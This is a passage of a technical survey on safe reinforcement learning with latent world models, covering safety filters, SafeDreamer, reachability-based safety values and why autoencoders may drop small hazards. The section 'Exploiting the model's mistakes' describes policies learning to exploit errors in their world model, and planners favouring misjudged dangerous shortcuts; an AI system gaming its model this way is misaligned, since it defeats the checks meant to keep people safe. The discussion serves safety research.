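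The harder condition to meet is the accuracy of the model. In every state, the probability that the model assigns to any event in the next step must be within ε/n of the true probability. With these settings the limit is 0.003, so if the true chance of a skid in the next step is 1%, the model's estimate must be between 0.7% and 1.3%. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption strong, and suggest that it may only need to hold in states that matter for safety. But a cautious agent rarely visits those states, so it has the least data about them.

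They also argue that Dreamer's training works towards this condition, because it reduces the KL divergence between the model's predictions and its estimates from real images. The 2024 version of the guarantee requires a KL between the true and learned dynamics of at most ε²/(2n²), or 0.0000045 nats with the Atari settings. DreamerV3 stops reducing its own KL once the total falls below 1 nat, which is more than 200,000 times that limit, so ordinary training doesn't ensure that the model is accurate enough.

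Using one model for both training and checking creates a further risk. Dreamer's policy learns from imagined rollouts, so if the model leaves out a hazard, the policy may learn actions that lead into it. The filter then checks those actions with the same model and doesn't detect the hazard. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends separating the component that controls the final action from the planner, partly because the planner and the world model can share an error.

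The guarantee also does not cover what happens after the filter rejects an action. Safety then depends on the fallback policy, which starts untrained in AMBS.

### Checking whether the agent could still recover

In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the rollout still begins with the proposed action, but the fallback policy chooses every action after it. The filter thus estimates whether the agent could get to safety after taking the proposed action.

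In the car example, this check makes the filter brake at the last action from which the car can still stop. At 45.2 metres from the wall, one more coasting action leaves 40.4 metres, which is enough for the fallback policy to stop the car, so the filter allows it. From 40.4 metres, another coasting action would leave only 35.6, and the rollout ends in a collision, so the filter brakes immediately. This works whether or not the main policy has learned to brake. The rollout must cover the whole stop, about 16 actions here, and the theory behind RECREG assumes that some finite horizon is always long enough. Goodall and Belardinelli use stopping distance as an example of when this assumption is reasonable.

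RECREG also limits the risk over a whole episode. Each action that AMBS accepts may carry a small risk, and over hundreds of actions these risks can make an accident likely. RECREG gives each step its own risk limit, and the limits can add up to no more than the total the designer allows. For a 5% risk over 1,000 steps, an equal split allows 0.005% per step. The total limit holds if every check is correct and the fallback policy is safe enough from the starting state. In small environments with a countable set of states, RECREG met its safety target in almost all cases.

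With DreamerV3, however, Goodall and Belardinelli used a fixed limit of 1% per step. These limits add up to 1,000% over the 1,000 steps of a Safety Gym episode, so the guarantee for the whole episode no longer applies. Checking a limit as low as 0.005% would require sampling tens of thousands of futures per action, because a smaller sample would usually contain no violations.

In Safety Gym, RECREG and AMBS performed almost the same over five runs. On the simplest task, the violation rate was 5.6% for plain DreamerV3, 0.4% for AMBS and 0.5% for RECREG. The average score fell from 22.2 with plain DreamerV3 to 16.7 with AMBS and 17.3 with RECREG. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, RECREG scored higher than AMBS but had slightly more violations. Either filter roughly doubled training time. RECREG's check is better founded, but it has not yet produced fewer violations than AMBS with a latent world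 model, perhaps because both methods depend on the same learned predictions.

Other recent work changes the model or avoids rollouts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) replaces the latent world model with Gaussian processes, which also estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a latent state but uses several networks to estimate an action's future cost directly, then compares it with the agent's remaining safety budget. *DreamGuard* (2026) checks the actions of software agents that run on language models. It uses a recurrent latent model to predict the state that would follow an action, and estimates both the immediate hazard and the risk accumulated over the sequence so far. It does not reconstruct the raw observations, because doing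 so takes a lot of computation and does not directly show whether an action is safe.

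## Can a policy learn to avoid danger from imagined futures?

A safety filter can block a dangerous action, but the policy may propose it again at the next step. Latent shielding and AMBS dealt with this by adding penalties to the policy's training. The methods in this section mainly use predicted danger to train the policy or to choose between whole plans, so that fewer actions need overriding.

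### Early work on warehouse vehicles

*The Dreaming Variational Autoencoder for Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2018) introduced an early example, the Dreaming Variational Autoencoder. It predicts the next state from the current state and action, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on the predictions. *Towards Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Industry-near Environments* (2019) reports that the first version had severe trouble with continuous states. The second version used separate parts for compressing observations, predicting how they change, and acting.

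Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo (2020), in *Towards safe reinforcement-learning in industrial grid-warehousing*, applied the idea to vehicles that move goods around a grid. They define the risk of an action as

risk = w × entropy − (1 − w) × normalised expected return,

where entropy measures how undecided the policy is and w sets the balance between the two terms. A further constraint limits the model's prediction error. They report safer training than with model-free methods, at similar final performance. The formula has no separate danger signal, however, although a designer can add known catastrophes. An action that usually earns a lot and occasionally wrecks a vehicle can therefore have a low risk score. The group later developed a successor called ORACLE, but the methods below come from a different line of work, which mostly predicts danger separately from reward.

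### The Lagrange multiplier

Once danger and reward are separate, the agent needs to know how much reward a unit of danger is worth. In most of these methods, this exchange rate is the adjustable penalty weight λ described earlier, known as the *Lagrange multiplier*. It turns the constrained problem into

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

If a policy's cost exceeds the limit d, the bracket is positive and a large enough λ can make the whole expression arbitrarily low, so that policy cannot be the solution. If the cost is below the limit, the best λ is zero and only reward counts.

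Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, used a multiplier with a latent model trained on images. Their method, Safe SLAC, extends an agent whose model learns much as an RSSM does. The extended model also predicts whether each step has a cost, using labels from the simulator. A second network, the *safety critic*, estimates the total discounted cost that will follow an action under the current policy. The policy then minimises

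α ln π(a | z) − Q_r(z, a) + λQ_c(z, a).

Here Q_r is the estimated future reward and Q_c the safety critic's estimate. The first term keeps the policy random enough to explore.

The safety critic is trained to predict the cost of each recorded step plus its own discounted estimate for the next step, so the cost of a crash passes back to earlier actions. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Safe SLAC uses for cost, a crash that is certain to happen 100 steps ahead still adds 0.61 to the estimate. The critic can therefore account for dangers well beyond the end of a 15-step rollout. But Safe SLAC doesn't train its policy on imagined rollouts. Its model supplies the latent state, and both critics learn from recorded experience. Hogewind and colleagues found the results competitive with those of more complex methods.

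### SafeDreamer

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added imagined rollouts. It extended DreamerV3 with a cost predictor and a cost critic. The cost predictor plays the same role as the violation predictor in latent shielding and also trains with the rest of the model, on labels from the simulator. The cost critic estimates the costs incurred after the rollout ends.

One version of SafeDreamer updates its multiplier as follows. Let Δ be the predicted cost minus the limit. Then

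penalty = λΔ + ½μΔ², and the new λ = λ + μΔ,

unless that would make λ negative, in which case it becomes zero. The factor μ is 1 at first and can only grow. Suppose λ has its starting value of 0.01, the limit is 2 and the imagined rollouts give a cost of 2.6. Then Δ is 0.6, the penalty is 0.006 + 0.18 = 0.186, and λ rises to 0.61. At this point, a small increase in predicted cost hurts the policy 0.61 times as much as an equal loss of reward. If the next rollouts give a cost of 1.8, λ falls to 0.41.

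SafeDreamer has three variants. The simplest, OSRP (online safety-reward planning), has no multiplier and searches for a plan before every action:

1. The model rolls out 500 sequences of 15 actions from the current latent state.
2. The planner averages the predicted cost per step and scales it up to a full episode. A sequence counts as safe if the result is below the limit.
3. If enough sequences are safe, the planner ranks those by predicted reward. Otherwise it ranks all the sequences by predicted cost, lowest first.
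4. The planner fits a new distribution to the best sequences and samples from it again, for six rounds in total.
5. The agent takes the first action of a sequence drawn from the final distribution, then plans again from the next image.

With these settings, each action requires 45,000 one-step predictions. To pass the safety test in a 1,000-step episode with a cost limit of 2, a plan's predicted costs over the 15 steps must add up to less than 0.03, so one confidently predicted violation rules it out. The test ignores everything after the fifteenth step.

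OSRP-Lag addresses this by ranking the safe sequences by reward minus λ times the long-term cost, which includes the critic's estimate. λ depends on the cost of real episodes and is capped at 0.1. One unsafe step over the limit raises λ to the cap, so a much worse episode can't raise it further.

The third variant, BSRP-Lag, plans "in the background". It trains a policy on 15-step imagined rollouts, using the multiplier update from the example above. When the agent acts, the policy chooses an action without a search. This is much faster, but the policy must already have learned how to handle each danger.

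Huang and colleagues set the limit at 2 because the cost predictor gives small positive values even in safe states. With a limit of zero, the planner would reject nearly every plan.

### SafeDreamer's results from images

The main comparison used five image-based tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Simulated robots had to reach goals, push a box or press buttons while avoiding obstacles. Each experiment had five training runs, and Huang and colleagues compared the agents after 2 million steps. BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier Dreamer-based method, with 94.3% less cost. Safe SLAC's cost leveled off at a higher value, which Huang and colleagues attribute to errors in its world model.

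The two older methods originally used a cost limit of 25. Huang and colleagues lowered it to 2 for this comparison but kept most other settings, so some of the gap may come from settings suited to a looser limit.

They also compared BSRP-Lag with plain DreamerV3 on two image-based driving tasks. In FormulaOne, the car has to avoid barriers and fences. In Car-Racing, any step on which a wheel skids counts as unsafe.

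| Task | DreamerV3: reward | BSRP-Lag: reward | DreamerV3: cost per episode | BSRP-Lag: cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne | 32.2 | 25.3 | 56.4 | 0.43 |
| Car-Racing | 775 | 763 | 580 | 0.04 |

Avoiding skids barely reduced reward, whereas avoiding barriers reduced it by about a fifth. These figures are for trained agents. SafeDreamer collects its first data by taking random actions, so it does not prevent violations early in training.

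No variant was best on every task. With moving obstacles, OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag, perhaps because it could make a new prediction at every step. In the box-pushing task, BSRP-Lag learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push it quickly. Neither online planner reliably found this technique, possibly because planning 15 steps ahead with a limited number of samples was not enough.

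### Switching between two policies

In *Nightmare Dreamer*, Oseni, Wang and colleagues train two policies inside an RSSM. One maximises reward, and the other reduces predicted cost while imitating the first. Before each action, the agent rolls out the reward policy and adds up the predicted costs. If the sum exceeds the budget, the safe policy chooses the action.

This resembles AMBS, but the safe policy also learns to imitate the reward policy. A separate network learns to tell the two policies' actions apart, and the safe policy receives a bonus for actions that look like the reward policy's. The bonus encourages the safe policy to keep working on the task instead of just braking in front of a hazard.

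The danger signal again comes from the simulator, which assigns a cost of 1 to each step outside a boundary. Oseni and colleagues tested two robots on one task, driving in a circle, and report almost no cost after a million steps. They compare their method only with model-free methods, which had ten million steps, so the results don't show whether using two policies works better than SafeDreamer's approach.

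### Danger scores from a vision-language model

A simulator can report every collision, a signal that real roads lack. In *VLM-SAFE*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025) obtained an extra danger signal from a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text. They gave it front-camera images and the car's speed from recorded simulated driving, and asked for a score from 0 (a crash is imminent) to 1 (an empty road). A DreamerV3 model learned to predict both this score and the simulator's own cost, which combines collision risk, time to collision, distance to other objects and lane departure. The policy learned from these recordings and imagined rollouts, without any new driving.

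The score sets how strongly the policy learns from reward in a given state. Each example has the weight

(ε + (1 − ε) × score) × exp(β × reward advantage),

where the reward advantage is how much better the action is than average. With ε at 0.1, a state with a score of 0.9 gets a factor of 0.91, and one with a score of 0.2 gets 0.28. The policy therefore learns about three times as much from reward in the safer state. Within one state, however, every action has the same factor, so the score does not make braking look better than accelerating. Only the cost and its multiplier can do that.

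VLM-SAFE had the lowest average cost in three of six groups of driving tasks. On right turns, it had the highest cost of the five methods and completed 19% of routes, while a standard method that learns from recordings without a world model completed 60%. Adding the scores to a version that had only the multiplier reduced the average cost in all six groups, though results varied widely between runs in several of them.

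### Danger labels from a person

DROPJ, a method from Kazantzidis and colleagues, relies on a person to identify danger. In Car Racing, the main test, driving on grass was the unsafe state. The researchers trained an autoencoder and a recurrent network on 600 recorded drives, then had someone drive inside the learned model for about five minutes, partly to visit unsafe states on purpose. The person then compared 500 pairs of short clips from these imagined drives, marking whether each clip was safe and, if both in a pair were, which was better.

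These answers train a reward model. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

When both clips are safe, the training target for the preferred one is 0.75. The loss is then lowest when its reward exceeds the other's by ln 3, or about 1.1. When only one clip is safe, the target is 1. No finite gap reaches that target, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. Two unsafe clips get a target of 0.5, so brushing the grass and spinning across it count as equally bad.

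Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that this makes the reward model prioritise safety. The proof concerns how strongly each type of answer affects training and does not bound the number of violations.

To drive, the agent samples action sequences in the model and follows the start of the one with the highest predicted reward. Over ten test drives per method, adding safety answers to preferences significantly reduced the share of time the car spent on grass. The car also slowed down more in turns and scored lower. Training the agent caused no new violations because it happened entirely inside the model, whereas a standard model-free agent spent roughly 50,000 steps on grass while learning. This comparison leaves out some unsafe driving in the recorded drives.

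### SafeDojo and robot arms

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the approach to robot arms that follow written instructions. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The policy trains inside a video model, where a small network predicts the chance of hitting an obstacle at each of the next eight steps.

The video model contains a variational autoencoder but is not a latent world model in the sense used here. It builds on Wan2.2, a pretrained video generator whose autoencoder compresses the frames. A diffusion transformer then predicts what happens next by gradually removing noise. SafeDojo retrains only the transformer.

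The collision labels come from a simulator. For each of four groups of tasks, the models trained on 750 recordings with collisions and 750 without. The policy then trained on imagined sequences, with a multiplier that rose when the predicted danger exceeded a limit. SafeDojo's policy needed no new unsafe runs, while SafeVLA, a safety-trained policy that learned without a world model, went through 4,282 while training for one task group.

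The headline result is the share of runs that complete the task without a collision. With obstacles placed as in training, it was 53.25% for SafeDojo and 45.00% for SafeVLA. With new placements, the two were almost equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%. But this measure also rises when a policy completes more tasks. Averaging the task-by-task results for collisions alone gives a different picture:

| Runs without a collision | Before safety training | SafeVLA | SafeDojo |
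|---|---|---|---|
| Training placements | 63.9% | 71.3% | 72.8% |
| New placements | 70.6% | 75.9% | 73.8% |

SafeDojo made the original policy safer, but its advantage over SafeVLA came mainly from completing more tasks. On real robots, with ten trials per task, SafeDojo completed 35 of 50 trials without touching the obstacle, compared with 18 for SafeVLA.

### Exploiting the model's mistakes

A policy that trains inside a model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, as the Doom agent did when it trained at low temperature in a model that generated no fireballs.

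Online planning has the same weakness. Suppose 100 of 500 candidate plans take a dangerous shortcut, and the cost predictor has a 2% chance of misclassifying each one as safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is misclassified is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Because the shortcut earns more reward, the planner will tend to rank that plan near the top. SafeDreamer averages over several of the best plans, which reduces the effect of a single error. Averaging helps less when similar plans share the same error, which often happens when the errors come from the same network.

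SafeDreamer and Nightmare Dreamer can correct such mistakes because they keep collecting real experience. If the policy acts on an error in the model, its next real attempt produces data that can correct the error. On the test track, though, that attempt would end in a crash. VLM-SAFE learns only from recordings, so it cannot correct itself this way and instead keeps its policy close to the recorded behaviour.

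The model also needs examples of failure. VLM-SAFE's recordings came from skilled driving agents that rarely crashed. In the few states where a collision was imminent or had already happened, the vision-language model often gave scores that were too high. Qu and colleagues attribute this in part to the vision-language model's limited ability to recognise accidents and to the front camera, which could not show another car hitting the vehicle from behind. They had to cap the scores in these states using the simulator's cost, which would not be available on a real road.

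Kazantzidis and colleagues say that the recordings should include past failures or controlled unsafe runs, such as a car gently stopping against foam barriers. Their driving agent coped surprisingly well with a model trained on only 25 drives that could barely reproduce turns, but planning failed with 10 drives. Performance held up when 60% of the safety labels for pairs of safe clips were wrong, but collapsed when more than about 15% of the labels for pairs involving an unsafe clip were wrong.

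These failures don't have to come from the agent itself. SafeDojo's came from simulated recordings, and its collision predictor scored 91% to 97% at separating contact from no contact on held-out imagined sequences, where guessing would score 50%. Even so, *SafeDojo* cautions that meeting the safety limit in imagination does not establish that the real constraint holds. On one task, the policy's predicted danger was 0.10, below the limit of 0.2, yet 28% of its test runs had a collision. The two figures measure different things, since the first averages the highest predicted contact probabilities and the second counts runs with a collision.

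## How can the model tell that an accident has become unavoidable?

Most of the predictors described so far estimate whether a particular policy or plan will lead to an unsafe state. A safety filter also has to detect the last moment when a different course of action could still prevent the accident. RECREG does this by rolling out the fallback policy after each proposed action. Other methods train a single function that predicts, for any state, whether an accident can still be avoided, so the filter doesn't need a long rollout each time.

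### Safe but doomed

In a simplified example, a car has 2 free cells between it and a wall. In each step it can brake, which lowers its speed by 1, and then it moves forward as many cells as its speed. At speed 2, the car brakes to 1 and moves one cell, then brakes to 0 and stops with one free cell left. At speed 3, it brakes to 2 and uses up both free cells, then brakes to 1 and hits the wall.

Both cars start with a *safety margin*, here the number of free cells, of 2, and neither is in an unsafe state. But the faster car is in a *doomed state*, one that is still safe but from which every sequence of actions leads to an unsafe state. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes such states as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, because an action that breaks no rule now can make a later disaster unavoidable. Roboticists also use the older term "inevitable collision state", which *Safe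 Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) applies to aircraft flying close to the ground.

### The safety Bellman equation

The *safety value* V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will have from state s onwards if it acts as safely as it can. At speed 2 the car's margins are 2, 1 and 1, so V is 1. At speed 3 they are 2, 0 and −1, so V is −1. A negative value means that the agent is already in an unsafe state or can no longer avoid one.

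Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, computes V with the safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}.

Here ℓ(s) is the current margin, which is negative in unsafe states, and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. The maximum selects the safest action, and the minimum keeps the worst margin along the way. For the fast car, V is −1 at the wall, min{0, −1} = −1 one step earlier, and min{2, −1} = −1 one step before that.

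Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards instead. The fast car's margins add up to 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, a positive total for a run that ends in a crash. With a minimum, earlier safety can't make up for a later collision. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the minimum preserves the fact that a trajectory entered an unsafe state at some point. Methods that add up costs, such as SafeDreamer, avoid the problem by giving safe states a cost of zero.

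The equation also guarantees that if V(s) is zero or more, an agent that keeps choosing the safest action never enters an unsafe state. Each such action leads to a state whose value is at least as high, and the margin is never lower than the value.

Exact solutions usually require a grid over all possible states, which becomes impractical beyond a few dimensions. A neural network can approximate V, but the equation may have many solutions. For a car parked permanently with 2 free cells, it reads V = min{2, V}, and every number up to 2 satisfies that. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ below 1:

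V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}.

The only solution for the parked car is now 2. According to *λ-Reachability* (2026), γ can be read as the probability that the episode continues, and the solution approaches the original safety value as γ approaches 1.

However, the discount can hide a distant accident. If the fast car's margin stays at −1 after the crash, its starting value is −0.61 with γ at 0.9, but +0.11 with γ at 0.7. Even with γ at 0.995, if the margin is +1 before an accident and −1 ever after, a doomed state gets a positive value when the accident is more than 138 steps away. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) makes a similar objection to some discounted formulations and proposes one that keeps the original meaning.

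### Latent safety filters

For a robot lifting an open bag of sweets, nobody can easily write down the state, the dynamics or a margin for spilling. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learned all three from recordings. Their filter, LatentSafe, takes three stages to train:

1. A world model learns an encoder and latent dynamics from recorded behaviour, including some failures.
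2. A classifier learns from labelled images to output a positive number for safe latent states and a negative one for unsafe states. This output serves as the margin ℓ(z).
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a safety value and a fallback policy inside the world model, using the discounted equation. The fallback policy learns to choose the action with the highest safety value.

The classifier's loss is

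average over safe examples of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + average over unsafe examples of max(0, δ + ℓ(z)).

The positive constant δ prevents the classifier from reducing the loss to zero by giving every state a margin of zero. The third stage requires no new unsafe behaviour and no demonstrations of how to recover.

Before the robot takes a proposed action, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow. If the safety value of that state is above a threshold ε, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it takes the fallback policy's action. One predicted step is enough because the safety value already accounts for what comes later. In theory ε can be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.3 or 0.4 to allow for errors.

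An RSSM predicts a random next state, so the equation averages V over the possibilities. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of leading to a state with a value of +1 and a 10% chance of leading to a doomed state with a value of −1. The average is +0.8, well above the threshold, despite the 10% chance of an unavoidable accident. Nakamura and colleagues mention using the worst of several samples as a more cautious alternative.

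### Tests of LatentSafe

The simplest test used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and steers around a circular obstacle. The exact safety value is known for this problem, so Nakamura and colleagues could check the learned value against it. LatentSafe, which received images and the car's heading, classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a network given the true state. From 250 starting points where a collision was avoidable, its fallback policy avoided the collision 240 times, compared with 246 for the other network.

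The filter was too cautious when the world model's training data contained no right turns, because it classified a crash as unavoidable if only a right turn could prevent it.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch or tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected an unsafe state only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. The safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

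The comparison below covers 50 trials per method. The unfiltered agent was a DreamerV3 policy with a penalty for toppling blocks. SQRL, a filter that estimates the discounted risk of a violation, used the same world model and classifier as LatentSafe.

| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
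| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| LatentSafe | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The robot failed 14 times with the looser SQRL filter and 10 times with LatentSafe, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference is clearer with the stricter SQRL filter, which prevented the robot from finishing most of its trials.

For the test with a real robot and a bag of Skittles, Nakamura and colleagues replaced the RSSM with DINO-WM, a transformer that predicts features from a pretrained image network. This model is not trained like a variational autoencoder. It learned from 1,300 recordings, 150 of them demonstrations that spilled Skittles. A policy that was deliberately trained badly spilled in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four trials, only one Skittle spilled. A well-trained policy dropped one Skittle in 15 trials without the filter and one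 in 15 with it.

The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image features carried over to the new bags while the learned dynamics did not.

### An earlier barrier method

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, had already adapted another tool from control theory to an RSSM. A *barrier function* B is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and limits how quickly the agent may approach danger. In its simplest form, their condition is

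(1 + α)B(next state) > B(current state).

With α at 0.25, B can fall by at most a fifth per step, so it can approach zero but cannot become negative. The method trains B and the policy together on imagined rollouts and adds a penalty whenever one of the conditions fails. This changes what the policy learns but does not override its actions.

Doomed states make these conditions contradictory. The car at speed 3 is still safe, so B must be positive, but two steps later B must be negative, and no action can prevent the drop. Training therefore can't satisfy all the conditions and can only find a compromise between them. The safety Bellman equation avoids this contradiction because V can be negative before the accident happens.

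Zhan and colleagues tested the method on six image-based Safety Gym tasks. Its trained policies had lower safety costs than those of LAMBDA and Safe SLAC on all six tasks, and it had fewer violations during training on five of them. They offer no formal guarantee of safety, and consider some violations unavoidable for an agent that sees an unfamiliar environment through a single front camera.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

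LatentSafe either accepts an action or hands control to the fallback policy, which may keep the bag safe by never lifting it. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, developed LatentCBF to make smaller corrections. It looks for the action a that is closest to the proposed one and satisfies

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α(Q(z, a_safe) − ε).

Q is the safety value of taking an action in latent state z, a_safe is the fallback policy's action, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.05, α is 0.9 and the fallback action has a value of 0.45, an action is acceptable if its value is at least 0.41. The robot therefore gives up only a little safety at each step, and less as it approaches danger.

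Existing latent safety values are poorly suited to this search. A classifier's output tends to be positive and nearly the same for all safe states, then drop abruptly at the boundary. The safety value has a similar shape, so gentle braking and no braking get almost equal scores until the last moment.

The paper proves a bound on how steep the safety value can be:

L_V ≤ L_ℓ × max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL)}.

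L_V and L_ℓ are the steepest slopes of the safety value and the margin, and L is the largest factor by which the dynamics can multiply the distance between two states. The bound requires γL to be below 1, which may not hold when objects collide. Under that condition, a smooth margin is enough for a smooth safety value. The bound does not show that a steep margin always produces a steep safety value, so it supports less than the paper concludes from it.

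The training data cause a separate problem because LatentSafe learns Q from its fallback policy's actions, which may never include grasping the bag, whereas LatentCBF must evaluate actions close to those of the task policy. Nakamura and colleagues therefore used the task policy to generate half of the imagined rollouts. To smooth the margin without extra labels, they added a penalty, (‖∇ℓ‖ − β)², that pushes the slope of ℓ towards a small target β at points between safe and unsafe examples.

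In a simulated driving task, the penalty reduced the largest one-step change in the margin by 86%. With the smoother margin, LatentCBF's average correction was 45% smaller than a switching filter's, and neither had a collision in 100 runs. However, smoothing the margin had made the switching filter's corrections larger, and LatentCBF's corrections were about 27% smaller than those the switching filter made with the original margin.

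On the real robot, the unfiltered policy spilled sweets in 62% of 60 trials and lifted the bag safely in 38%. The switching filter and LatentCBF both prevented every spill. The switching filter completed only 38% of the trials because the robot stalled in the rest, while LatentCBF completed 80%. LatentCBF can score 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds because it evaluates Q directly instead of predicting the next state for each action.

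### Choosing the constraint at run time

LatentSafe needs a new classifier and a new safety value for every new constraint. In AnySafe, the user instead supplies an image of what the robot must avoid, such as chocolates in a certain part of a table. The margin is

ℓ(z; c) = −similarity(z, c),

where c is the latent state of the user's image. A small additional network extracts the features relevant to safety before the comparison. AnySafe trains one safety value for many constraints by treating randomly chosen recorded images as things to avoid.

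Conformal calibration determines how similar a state must be to an unsafe one to count as unsafe itself. Agrawal and colleagues collected pairs of images that match by the user's criterion, such as two car positions less than half a metre apart. They then set the similarity threshold so that a new matching pair would meet it with at least a chosen probability.

In a simulated driving test with 50 constraints, AnySafe wrongly classified 8.2% of doomed or unsafe states as safe, compared with 4.1% for a filter trained on a single constraint. Its fallback policy avoided the forbidden area from 92.4% of starting points, compared with 90.8% for the single-constraint filter. Without the additional network, AnySafe wrongly classified 48% of doomed or unsafe states as safe, so the world model's own similarity measure was not enough.

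When a real robot swept chocolates across a table, AnySafe kept them out of the forbidden region in more than 98% of recorded states. Training the additional network required labelled object positions, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that the user's image resembles the world model's training data. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) addresses constraints that the user describes in words.

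### What remains of the guarantee

The classical guarantee requires the true dynamics, a margin with the correct sign in every state, and an exact solution of the equation. A latent safety filter approximates all three.

With learned dynamics, the safest action leads to a state of equal or higher value in the model, but the real state may be worse, as it was with the M&M's bags. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a simulation in which LatentSafe intervened only after a vase had tilted too far to recover.

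With a learned margin, a positive safety value no longer rules out an unsafe state, because the classifier may have labelled it safe. AnySafe's calibration limits how often, on average, the margin misses a match, but it doesn't cover errors in the safety value. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to the margin and the safety value, and assume that the additional error is small.

The learned safety value also satisfies the equation only approximately, and discounting allows it to fall even when the agent takes the best action. In LatentSafe's simplest test, the fallback policy failed from 10 of 250 recoverable starting points, even though the world model was trained on data covering the whole problem. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their practical method has no formal guarantee.

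Some later methods are more cautious where the model may be wrong. UNISafe, for example, treats states as unsafe when an ensemble's predictions disagree too much. Cao and Bansal compare each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation. Their filter then uses the lowest safety value among latent states near the prediction, and it widens this search as recent errors grow. The filter can respond only after errors have appeared, and it has no formal safety guarantee.

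Proofs can restore part of the guarantee under additional assumptions. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, derive conditions under which a guarantee for the latent state also holds for the real system. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calculates the safety value for the worst case in a calibrated set of possible dynamics. If the set contains the real latent dynamics, this value never overestimates safety. The proof assumes that the encoder adds no further uncertainty, so it does not cover hazards missing from the latent state.

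## What must the latent state contain for a warning to be right?

A latent safety filter could solve the safety Bellman equation exactly and still miss an accident, because the equation is defined over latent states, which may leave out information needed to predict the accident. Warnings from both latent safety filters and violation predictors depend on several assumptions about the latent state and the data used to learn it.

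| Assumption | What can go wrong on the test track if it fails |
|---|---|
| The latent state keeps what matters for safety. | A traffic cone appears in the image but not in the latent state, so no imagined rollout ever hits it. |
| The latent state summarises the past well enough to predict the future. | The wheels slipped ten seconds ago, the memory has lost this, and the rollout brakes as if the road were dry. |
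| The model's randomness matches the world's. | Real stops vary by 1 metre and imagined stops by 2, so the estimated risk is wrong even though the average stop is right. |
| The training data contain failures, or the events that lead to them. | No recording contains a skid, so the rollouts contain none either. |
| The labels mark unsafe states correctly. | The labels count a scrape along the barrier as safe, and the violation predictor learns to do the same. |

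### How reconstruction can drop a hazard

A variational autoencoder trades reconstruction error against the KL divergence, so it can leave a small hazard out of its latent state. Suppose the hazard is a 4 by 4 pixel patch in a 64 by 64 colour image, which is 48 of the 12,288 values. The patch is always in the same place, differs from its background by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and is present in half the frames.

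If the latent state leaves the patch out, the decoder's best guess lies halfway between "patch" and "no patch". Each of the 48 values is then off by 0.1 in every frame. With a decoder variance of 1, this costs

½ × 48 × 0.1² = 0.24 nats per frame.

Encoding the patch removes that error, but the latent state must then contain the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. This adds at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the average KL. The total loss is therefore 0.45 nats lower when the latent state omits the hazard. A noisier code with only partial information about the patch also gives a higher total loss than omitting it, because it always adds more than twice as much to the KL as it removes from the error.

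Encoding a patch of 7 by 7 pixels would save 0.74 nats, enough to make it worthwhile. Rarer patches are less worth encoding. If the small patch appears in one frame in a hundred, encoding it saves 0.0095 nats but uses 0.056, almost six times as much.

The decoder's variance matters just as much. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) analysed a linear variational autoencoder, whose best solution can be worked out exactly. If the decoder's variance is fixed and too large, the model treats a weak pattern in the data as noise and does not encode it. In the linear case, a pattern is encoded only if its own variance exceeds the decoder's. The patch has a variance of 48 × 0.1² = 0.48, which is below a decoder variance of 1. With a decoder variance of 0.1, encoding the patch would reduce the reconstruction loss by 2.4 nats,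 well above what it would add to the KL term. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the model needs to learn the decoder's variance along with its other parameters.

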